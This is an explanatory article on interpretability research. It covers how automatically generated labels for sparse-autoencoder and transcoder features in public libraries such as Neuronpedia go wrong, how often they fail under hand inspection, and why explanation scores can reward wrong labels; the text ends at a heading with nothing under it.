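# How errors in automatically generated feature labels reach published interpretability claims

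## Feature labels and the public libraries that supply them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside the model represent. In much of this work, software now splits the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of separate items called features, and a second language model writes a short description of each. Public websites collect these descriptions, and researchers search them, quote them and use them to choose their next experiments. Many of the descriptions are accurate, but some are wrong, and a published conclusion can rest on a wrong one that nobody checked against the numbers.

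### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A neuron is a single number in one layer of a model, and many neurons activate on several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the model's activity, which are fixed combinations of many neurons, and hope that each direction stands for one concept.

The usual tool for finding directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public release of such networks for Google's Gemma 3 models, give its two steps as follows:

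$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the list of n numbers that describes the model's activity at one token. The first line, the encoder, produces f(x), a list of M feature strengths, where M is much larger than n and the function σ sets nearly all the strengths to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each nonzero feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to approximate x. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and its approximation and the number of features in use. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* range from about 16,000 to a million features for a single point in a single layer.

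A finished SAE is a table of numbered, unnamed directions. McDougall and colleagues call these directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts they may or may not match.

A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Whereas an SAE reproduces the activity that goes into it, a transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed why this helps anyone who wants to trace a computation from layer to layer. Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is a simple product:

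$$\text{contribution} = z \times (d \cdot e)$$

The number z is the earlier feature's strength on this text, d is the direction that the earlier feature adds to the model's activity, and e is the direction that switches the later feature on. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Attribution graphs, which diagram how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt, use this kind of arithmetic. Some use cross-layer transcoders, which also predict contributions to every later MLP. The dictionaries are large here too, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each.

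Even a careful human reader cannot label every feature. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, then looked at the texts that activated each one most. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. For the other 21, they were unsure or saw no pattern, but a pipeline that labels every feature will label those too.

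### How a language model writes a label

The method goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 texts that activated a GPT-2 neuron, with the activation noted beside each token, and asked it for a short explanation. They then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. OpenAI, where they worked, released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and stated that the vast majority scored poorly, with a little over 1,000 scoring at least 0.8. The company presented the project as a step towards automating alignment research.

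*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open pipeline of the same kind for SAE features and illustrates it with a real feature related to going back.

The pipeline starts by running the language model, with the SAE attached, over a sample of 10 million tokens and recording where each feature activates. This feature activates on fragments such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The choice of sample matters because many features rarely or never activate on it, which leaves a labelling model little or nothing to work from. In a 131,000-feature SAE for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never activated on the sample, and 30% activated no more than 200 times.

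The pipeline then selects 40 fragments of 32 tokens each, marks the tokens where the feature is active, and lists the activation strength after each fragment. Many labelling methods use only the fragments with the strongest activation. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces specific labels that fit those fragments but fail on weaker activations. Sampling across the whole range produces broader labels, which are sometimes too broad to be useful.

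Another language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, is then prompted to describe what the fragments have in common. For the example feature, it generated "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal", or some other kind of shift. This description is much broader than going back, and would also fit a sentence about a ball rolling downhill. The broader description may be accurate, but the published illustration includes too few fragments to tell. The prompt also allows the labelling model to ignore uninformative examples, so a label need not fit every fragment used to produce it.

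Finally, the pipeline stores the label beside the feature's index number. Before storing a label, Paulo and colleagues test how well it lets a model separate texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. They released their labels for several Gemma and Llama SAEs through Neuronpedia, the largest of the public libraries described below.

### Why people do not write the labels

Models write the labels because people would take too long. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work, to label a million features. When the research group EleutherAI compared human and machine labels in July 2024, models labelled 350 features and one researcher labelled 35. The group judged the two sets of labels similar. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared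 with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

According to later figures from Paulo and colleagues, writing a million labels costs $200. The labels can be checked by detection, a test in which a model judges from the label whether each of 100 texts activates the feature. With a Llama model of the same size, this costs $588 per 100,000 features, roughly thirty times as much per feature as writing the labels. Anyone with a fixed budget can therefore label every feature but check only some of the labels, and the libraries largely fit this pattern.

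### What the libraries contain

The engineer Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia. In 2026, it let users search more than 50 million features and other directions, steer models (raise or lower a feature's activity while the model runs) and draw attribution graphs. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and a number of individual outside researchers supply most of its SAEs and transcoders.

Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page. According to the site's guide, *SAE Features*, the page shows the feature's label, the texts that activate it most, and the tokens it makes more or less likely to come next, which the site calls positive and negative logits. Some labels have a score of up to 100. Visitors can vote on a label, add their own, or type in a sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

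The labels for feature 5943 in Neuronpedia's layer-21 transcoder set for Gemma 2 2B show how much depends on the labelling method. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated two labels for this feature, "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code" and "cities". The tokens that the feature promotes most are Nairobi, London, Dublin, Sydney and Toronto. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, presents the second label as an improvement, and it plainly describes the promoted tokens better. But the feature's page also lists an activation density of 3.179%, or about one token in 31, and city names are very unlikely to come up that often in ordinary text. The long label tries to describe where the feature activates, while the short one describes what it makes the model more likely to write. Both could be fair descriptions, but a reader who sees only "cities" can't tell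 which kind it is.

The methods on offer differ mainly in what the labelling model receives:

- The oldest, on the page Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, reuses the prompts of Bills and colleagues, with tokens and activations in pairs. It tends to produce phrases such as "names of places or locations". A variant from May 2025 adds the promoted tokens and asks for fewer words.
- The method behind the label "cities", Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, supplies 24 tokens around the point of highest activation and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. It is an attempt to copy the labelling that the AI company Anthropic used for its own attribution graphs, and its labels often consist of a single word.
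- Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* is a simpler version without the promoted tokens.
- A more recent general method is meant for stronger labelling models.
- Some pages also carry labels from EleutherAI's method, which run to a full sentence or more.

Lin acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails, and scores that might help readers spot a bad label are frequently missing. For example, the page for the first neuron of GPT-2 Small has two labels, one about personal names or locations and the other about a particular basketball player and repeated numerals, and shows "No Scores" for both.

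The company Goodfire was the other main supplier. For *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), its researchers had Claude label features from examples across the whole range of activation. They reported that many of the most influential features activate on punctuation or special formatting tokens, and that Claude tended to label these as being about the token itself when the feature was storing information about the surrounding text. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) extended the work to a much larger model. Goodfire also removed features it judged harmful, which affects anyone searching for dangerous concepts. About 3.5% of the features in the larger SAE are missing, though that figure includes features that never activate.

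Goodfire published the weights of the larger SAE for download but offered the labels through its own API, which it had deprecated by February 2026. By then, Neuronpedia had generated its own labels for the same SAE. Its *Fall Update* announced them, along with new labels for many features of the older Gemma models. A feature's label on the site today can therefore differ from the one in a paper, even though the feature hasn't changed. Anyone who cites a label needs to record the method, the labelling model and the date, or keep a copy of the label.

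### The feature, its label and a claim about the model

A feature, its label and a claim about the model are easy to confuse. The feature is a direction in the model's activations, identified by an index number and fixed once the SAE or transcoder has finished training. The label is a written guess about the feature. A claim about the model is a statement someone makes using the label, for instance that the model retrieves knowledge of academic citations before answering a certain question.

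Lin gives an example in which the label of an unchanged feature was corrected. Even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the older method labelled feature 14110 in layer 20 of the Gemma transcoder set "citation numbers". The newer method supplied the tokens that come right after the point of highest activation. These were all the number 8, and the label became "say 8". If a researcher had found the feature active in an attribution graph and written that the model was drawing on scholarly references, the correction would invalidate that claim. It would not affect a claim that switching off feature 14110 changes the answer, because that claim does not depend on the label.

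A label error is a mismatch between the wording of a label and what the feature responds to or does. The mismatch can be small. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, since the feature ignores most uses of the word, and "stop after don't" is too narrow, since it omits "won't". The definition includes what a feature does because some features make little sense as responses to text. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words connected with reputation, although the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. Studies differ on when a loose label counts as wrong, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the criterion used.

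A label error propagates if correcting the label would change a later claim that relies on it. Many label errors never propagate, because nobody uses the feature or because the researcher reads the example texts and runs an experiment before choosing a name.

Labels enter claims by several routes, the simplest of which is search. Neuronpedia can rank features by how close their label text is to a query, so a search for "deception" may return a wrongly labelled feature and miss one that does track deception. In steering experiments, researchers often use labels to choose which feature to change and then to describe what the change did. Goodfire lists good automated labels among the things its steering evaluations depend on. In attribution graphs for the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, the "say 8" style of label appears by default when a user points at a feature in layers 16 to 25. Annotators therefore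 see these labels as they gather features into a supernode, a group that stands for one concept. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by June 2025.

The remaining two routes may involve no human reader. An AI agent can fetch labels through an API and use them as evidence about the model it is auditing. Neuronpedia also lets anyone download its labels in bulk, so they can be used to train new models, including models that describe features.

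## How labels go wrong, and how often

Paulo and colleagues found that a label written only from a feature's strongest activations tends to fail on the weaker ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied automated labels in the autumn 2025 cohort of the research programme SPAR, found that the strongest activations often look clean and suggest a single pattern. The weaker ones, which made up more than 98% of all activations, looked different and much noisier.

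### The kinds of error

Some labels are too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gemma feature that was labelled "belt" but activates on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years' experience under her belt". Every example that activates such a feature contains the word "belt", so the examples fit the broader label too. Nothing rules that label out unless the labelling model is also given sentences about belts that don't activate the feature.

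Labels also become too broad when the labelling model summarises the evidence too abstractly. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature whose strongest token is always "forever", across varied contexts. Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Another feature peaks on the word "lively", whether the text is about music, a place or a debate. Its label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres", which barely fits the debate example.

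Other labels are too narrow. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi, EleutherAI's open labelling software, on a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Delphi labelled feature 1 "The phrase 'so far'", but the feature also activates on "thus far" and on the first word of "to date". A short list of strong examples can easily contain only the most common phrase, which leaves the labelling model with no information about the others.

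Delphi's label for feature 11 in the same dictionary described patterns in the text that activates the feature, but a researcher who investigated by hand concluded that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. Delphi does not look at the tokens that a feature promotes, so more examples of activating text would not have helped.

A few labels are plainly false. Delphi attributed feature 6 to the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns connected with television. The two often occur together in "on television", which may explain the mistake. Delphi also described feature 36 as detecting "short substrings", but it responds to tokens that end in the letter u. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute this second mistake to language models being generally poor at noticing patterns in individual letters from a handful of examples.

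Some features are polysemantic, meaning they have no single meaning, and a neat label can't show this. Puri and colleagues found one that activates strongly on the word "each" but also on many unrelated general words. A label based on "each" describes only part of what the feature does. This happens partly because the labeling procedure produces one description per feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) write that the two recurring problems with automated labels are that they are too broad and that they overlook multiple meanings.

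Even an accurate label may not tell a reader which feature it belongs to. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled for an earlier study of circuits in Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M. The experts gave 101 of them the same label, "plural nouns", and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. Notes on some of the 101 mention algebra, scientific writing or several languages, so the features differ, but a statement that a model "uses a plural-noun feature" could refer to any of them. The rate of shared labels may differ in a whole dictionary. The most common labels in this collection mostly concern singular and plural forms, and a wider range of subjects would produce fewer repeats. However, a whole dictionary has many thousands of features, and having to describe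 them all in short phrases would produce more.

### Two inspections by hand

Finding out how often these errors occur requires checking labels one by one. Parkhamchuk and Payne did this for the first 50 features of their Gemma 2 2B dictionary, which has about 16,000 features at layer 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels through Delphi. They also obtained a human-written label for each feature, though standard automated tests later scored the human labels below Delphi's.

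A label passed only if it met all five requirements. It had to account for most of the feature's activations, be no longer than a sentence or two, stay accurate on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input to a feature that is about the output. Two were false. Three were technically correct but too long or unclear to be useful, such as an 89-word list of weekday markers and time ranges for a feature about dates and times in formal event announcements.

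Meng and colleagues wanted to use Neuronpedia's labels to train a model that describes features, so they first checked whether the labels were good enough. They randomly sampled 200 of the 262,000 features in a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the texts with the strongest activations had too little in common to reveal a pattern. The other 45 showed a coherent pattern, and of these, 23 had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones.

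These counts give very different error rates, depending on what goes into the numerator and the denominator. The table gives a 95% Wilson interval for each rate.

| What counts as an error | Inspection | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is plainly false | Parkhamchuk and Payne | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
| The feature has a coherent pattern but an inaccurate label | Meng and colleagues | 22 of 200 | 11% | 7% to 16% |
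| The label fails at least one of five requirements | Parkhamchuk and Payne | 19 of 50 | 38% | 26% to 52% |
| The label is inaccurate, counting only coherent features | Meng and colleagues | 22 of 45 | 49% | 35% to 63% |
| The feature lacks a coherent pattern, an accurate label or both | Meng and colleagues | 177 of 200 | 88.5% | 83% to 92% |

The intervals account only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the judges. The intervals for Parkhamchuk and Payne are also valid only if the first 50 features are typical of the rest.

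The 4% and the 88.5% are compatible because they measure different things. The 4% is the share of labels that are untrue, while the 88.5% consists mostly of features for which nobody could have written an accurate label from the texts shown. The two inspections are closest on outright wrong labels, at 4% and 11% of all features, and those intervals overlap. This comparison is still rough, because Meng and colleagues do not define an inaccurate label. If they counted labels that were much too broad or too narrow, the matching figure from Parkhamchuk and Payne would be 9 of 50, or 18%.

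The 49% may matter most to researchers who find features by searching. When they open a feature's page and see a clear pattern in the examples, they will tend to trust the label beside it, but in this sample the label was wrong about half the time. They can at least compare the label with the examples, which a program that downloads only the labels cannot do.

The choice of dictionary matters as well as the criterion. Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries at the same layer, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. They had a language model write new texts to fit each label, then compared how strongly those texts and randomly chosen texts activated the feature. The resulting score, which they call clarity, is

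$$\text{clarity} = |2p - 1|$$

where p is the share of pairs in which the text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than the random one. A useless label has a p of one half and a clarity of zero. The average clarity was 0.43 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger, which correspond to a p of roughly 0.72 and 0.65. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries split concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. The dictionary that Meng and colleagues sampled is four times larger again.

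Browsing a dictionary from feature 0 upwards can also give too favourable an impression of its labels. Training for the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries favours low-numbered features, which have to reconstruct much of the model's activity by themselves, and Meng and colleagues noticed that good labels were more common among these features. Parkhamchuk and Payne also started at feature 0, but their dictionary came from the earlier Gemma Scope release, which did not use this kind of training.

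### Labels that leave out the output

The 155 features without a pattern are a worse sign than they might seem, because the inspection used the strongest activations, which usually show the clearest patterns. But the inspection looked only at activating texts, not at the features' effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma write words connected with reputation. It would probably have been counted among the 155, even though its effect is easy to describe.

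Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to label a feature by its effects. The cheaper one needs no text at all. It takes the feature's direction v and applies the same final steps that the model uses to turn its internal activity into a score for each token:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm rescales the direction, and the matrix W_U converts it into one number per token in the vocabulary. The highest numbers belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The other method runs the model on 32 short random prompts, forces the feature to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. In both cases, a labelling model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

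Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels with steering. They amplified the labelled feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge model read the label and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, the judge was right 49% of the time with ordinary labels, which are written from activating texts. It was right 57% of the time with labels from the token projection, and about 66% with the best combinations of input and output evidence. The ordinary labels therefore carry some information about what a feature does, but not much, and the researchers acknowledge that the test is fairly noisy.

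They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both this test and a test on inputs. In 41 cases the labels were similar. In 23 they described different sides of the feature and made more sense together, and in another 23 the output label gave a more general version of the concept. In the other 13 the two labels had no clear relation. One feature at layer 19 activates on "references to political events and milestones" but promotes days, weeks and other measures of time. Another activates on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone searching ordinary labels for features about war could easily miss this one.

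In 59 of 100 cases, a label that had passed both tests still omitted something found in the output evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne's figure for output features, 7 of 50, is much lower because they counted only cases where the omission made the label wrong.

Giving the labelling model more activating texts does little to close this gap. When Puri and colleagues used 50 instead of 5, average clarity for the Gemma SAE rose from 0.56 to 0.60. Their score for the feature's effect on the output, which measures how far steering can increase the labelled concept in the model's text, stayed at 0.17. In another comparison, labels based on promoted tokens had a higher output score than Neuronpedia's labels (0.29 versus 0.21) but lower clarity (0.38 versus 0.43). Token lists are also a poor guide in early layers, and they can't describe a feature that isn't naturally expressed in words, such as one that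 tracks a token's position in the text.

Looking at outputs can also show that a seemingly dead feature can be activated. Neuronpedia lists some features as dead because no text in its sample activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these from Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text. Many features therefore lack a usable label only because the sample did not contain text that activates them.

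### Features that miss part of their own concept

An accurate description of the texts that activate a feature can still mislead readers if the feature doesn't activate on other texts of the same kind. If every text that activates a feature is a harmful request, "harmful requests" is an obvious label, but the feature may activate on only some harmful requests. Looking only at the activating texts can't reveal this, because they don't include the requests that fail to activate the feature.

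Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. To measure it, they collected 15 activating texts for each feature, asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They left the label out of the prompt so that a bad label could not lower the measured sensitivity.

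Tian and colleagues applied this to a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a million features. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which these figures do not support. The true share across the dictionary could well be higher than 6%, though, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that did not activate reliably on short extracts, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled.

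To test whether the generated texts were bad imitations, the researchers mixed those that had failed to activate a feature with real texts that did activate it and texts written for other features. People then rated the texts without knowing which were which. They found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, and judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated.

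Absorption is a known cause of some of these gaps. Because SAE training penalises the number of active features, a dictionary with separate features for mathematics and algebra can reduce that number by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. The mathematics feature then activates on mathematical texts except those about algebra, and few people would think to include that exception in the label.

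The usual way to expose an overly broad label is to look for similar cases where the feature is inactive. Ma and colleagues systematically search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, and use them to try to falsify the label. Random sentences are a much weaker test. Hardly any mention belts, so the label "belt" would separate them almost perfectly from sentences with "under someone's belt", whereas a sentence about a leather belt would reveal the problem. Ma and colleagues also replace the single phrase with a structured description made of several components, which allows for features with more than one meaning, and refine it step by step. They report better labels as a result.

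Such a counterexample shows that the label doesn't match the feature, but not which of the two is flawed. A more precise label fixes the problem for the belt feature. For the mathematics feature, a precise label would have to be "mathematics, except algebra", which is odd enough to suggest that the feature itself is flawed.

### Whether the fault lies in the label or the feature

Some of the fault lies in the labels, because new labels for the same dictionaries score higher on clarity. Puri and colleagues wrote their own with revised prompts and cleaner data, and average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 for the dictionary of 16,000 features and from 0.29 to 0.46 for the one of 65,000. Clarity also depended on the labelling model. It was 0.39 with the smallest Llama model they tried and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Tian and colleagues found the same weakness while designing their test. When they added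 the automated label to the examples in the prompt, the generated texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Even with better labels, the larger dictionary still scored lower. Sensitivity, which is measured without labels, shows a similar decline, so relabelling can only partly help these features. Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

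A more radical view is that researchers have been labelling the wrong units. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the usual reason for preferring SAE features to single neurons was largely a misreading. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2's neurons in 2023 and found at most about 1.7% of them interpretable. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

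One neuron in the essay responds to the Titanic and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. Many of these were cases where the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a similar neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. It activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The automated label describes when the neuron activates and does not mention John. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

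In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons before describing them. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that strongly activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easy version of the test, for the reason Ma and colleagues give. Tigges and colleagues also found that the strongest activations are the easiest to describe and have the most effect, and that some neurons really are polysemantic.

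A label can safely ignore weak activations only if the model relies little on them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If that held everywhere, a label based on strong activations would cover most of what matters. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models and found that many need far more of their neurons. Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of them on each token, with the lowest share in the largest model. Other researchers doubt the wider argument. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center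 estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

None of this work measures SAE labels, so it does not show that the features Meng and colleagues found incoherent would make sense as neurons. Puri and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the same labelling method for both, and got a mixed result. Neurons scored higher on clarity (0.67 against 0.57), while SAE features scored higher on purity (0.69 against 0.61), which measures whether strong activations occur only on the labelled concept. The neuron studies suggest a simple check on the 155 features without a pattern. Listing the tokens that each one promotes would show how many have a clear effect on the output, as the neuron that adds "John" does.

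## Why a high explanation score does not show that a label is right

The score beside a label on Neuronpedia measures how well a language model, given the label, could tell which texts or tokens activate the feature. A score of 85 does not mean that the label is 85% right or that someone has checked it, though readers may assume so. The score can be high for a wrong label or low for a careful one.

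### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI scored its GPT-2 labels by simulation. The score is the correlation between the strengths p that a model predicts for each token from the label and the actual strengths a:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

The sums run over all tokens, and the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions have an exact increasing linear relation to the feature's activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

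Predicting every token is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues designed cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, a judge model decides from the label whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some of the tokens in the text carry marks, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. A common way to score both is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{other texts rejected}}{\text{all other texts}}\right)$$

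Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on activating texts and its accuracy on the other texts, so guessing gives 0.5. The averaging matters when a test has many more texts of one kind. The fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 typically have twenty activating texts and five others, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

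### A score worked out by hand

One of EleutherAI's features activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test for it has five activating texts, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop", and five random texts that do not contain "stop". The judge applies each label literally. The last column replaces the random texts with five that use "stop" in other ways, such as "bus stop".

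| Label | Activating texts accepted | Score with random texts | Score with other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 5 of 5 | ½(1 + 1) = 1.0 | ½(1 + 0) = 0.5 |
| "stop after don't" | 3 of 5 | ½(0.6 + 1) = 0.8 | ½(0.6 + 1) = 0.8 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 5 of 5 | ½(1 + 1) = 1.0 | ½(1 + 1) = 1.0 |

With random texts, the label that is too broad scores the same as the correct one, and only the narrow label scores lower. Simulation has the same weakness. In "we won't stop at the bus stop", the broad label predicts activity on both uses of "stop", which gives a correlation of about 0.65 if each word is one token. But few random texts contain a second "stop", so the correlation over a whole test would stay close to 1.

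Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that OpenAI's test would rarely catch a label that is too broad. The test used five texts with top activations and five random ones. Their example is a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has a label covering both 2000 and 2001. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", it will appear in the five random texts in about 0.5% of tests. In the rest, the label gets a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

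They then checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted each label, and these words activated the neuron 64% of the time. The labels covered only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. A combined measure of the two had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. The test was strict, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, and correlations tend to be low when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1. But a reader looking for good labels would keep the ones in that range, and within it a higher score did not mean a better label.

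The sampling causes more of the problem than the correlation formula does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scoring measures by making a correct description much too specific or much too general and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both checks. Correlation passed when computed over all the data, but failed on OpenAI's mixture of top and random examples. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also failed. It is the probability that a judge ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one. Several studies of SAE labels report detection and fuzzing scores as AUROC.

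### High scores without the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests without seeing the label. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of a GPT-2 Small SAE.

The activating texts in these runs are 17 tokens long, and the software that prepared them put the strongest activation in the middle, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The software marks the tokens where the feature is strongly active, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating texts, the marks are at arbitrary positions and almost never on the ninth token. Chen's rule therefore classifies a text as activating whenever its ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models that judged the same texts with the label provided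 averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. A wrong guess would change where the marks fall in the non-activating texts. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage. A second rule avoids most of this problem by using only the number of marks. It scores 0.969, because non-activating texts carry 3.6 marks on average and activating texts carry 1.9.

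The cues vary between pipelines:

- Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token texts with the peak anywhere, and the centre rule drops to 0.552. The number of marks still gives 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though Chen found only 27 such runs, on 12 features.
- Delphi no longer centres its texts by default. But it marks the same position in every non-activating text, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Delphi had also shown ten of each feature's 50 activating test texts to the model that wrote the label.
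- OpenAI's data for simulation list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts.

None of this proves that the judges took the shortcut. For each of three judge models, Chen found 16 texts for which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, and the judges mostly answered correctly. It is less clear whether they use the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better.

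Chen also did not find that the centring changes which features score highest. For 49 features, Chen compared simulation scores on the stored texts with scores on ordinary web text cut at random points. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732, higher than the 0.512 between the stored-text scores and the centring cue. By the criterion Chen set in advance, this did not show that the cue reorders features. However, the test was not very sensitive. On artificial rankings, it began to detect a distortion only when the cue contributed about 60% of the score.

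The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on web text, although the two sets also differed in length and composition. A score of 0.84 on one pipeline may therefore be no better than 0.75 on another, and both are hard to interpret without the score of the best label-free rule on the same texts.

### Good scores from untrained models

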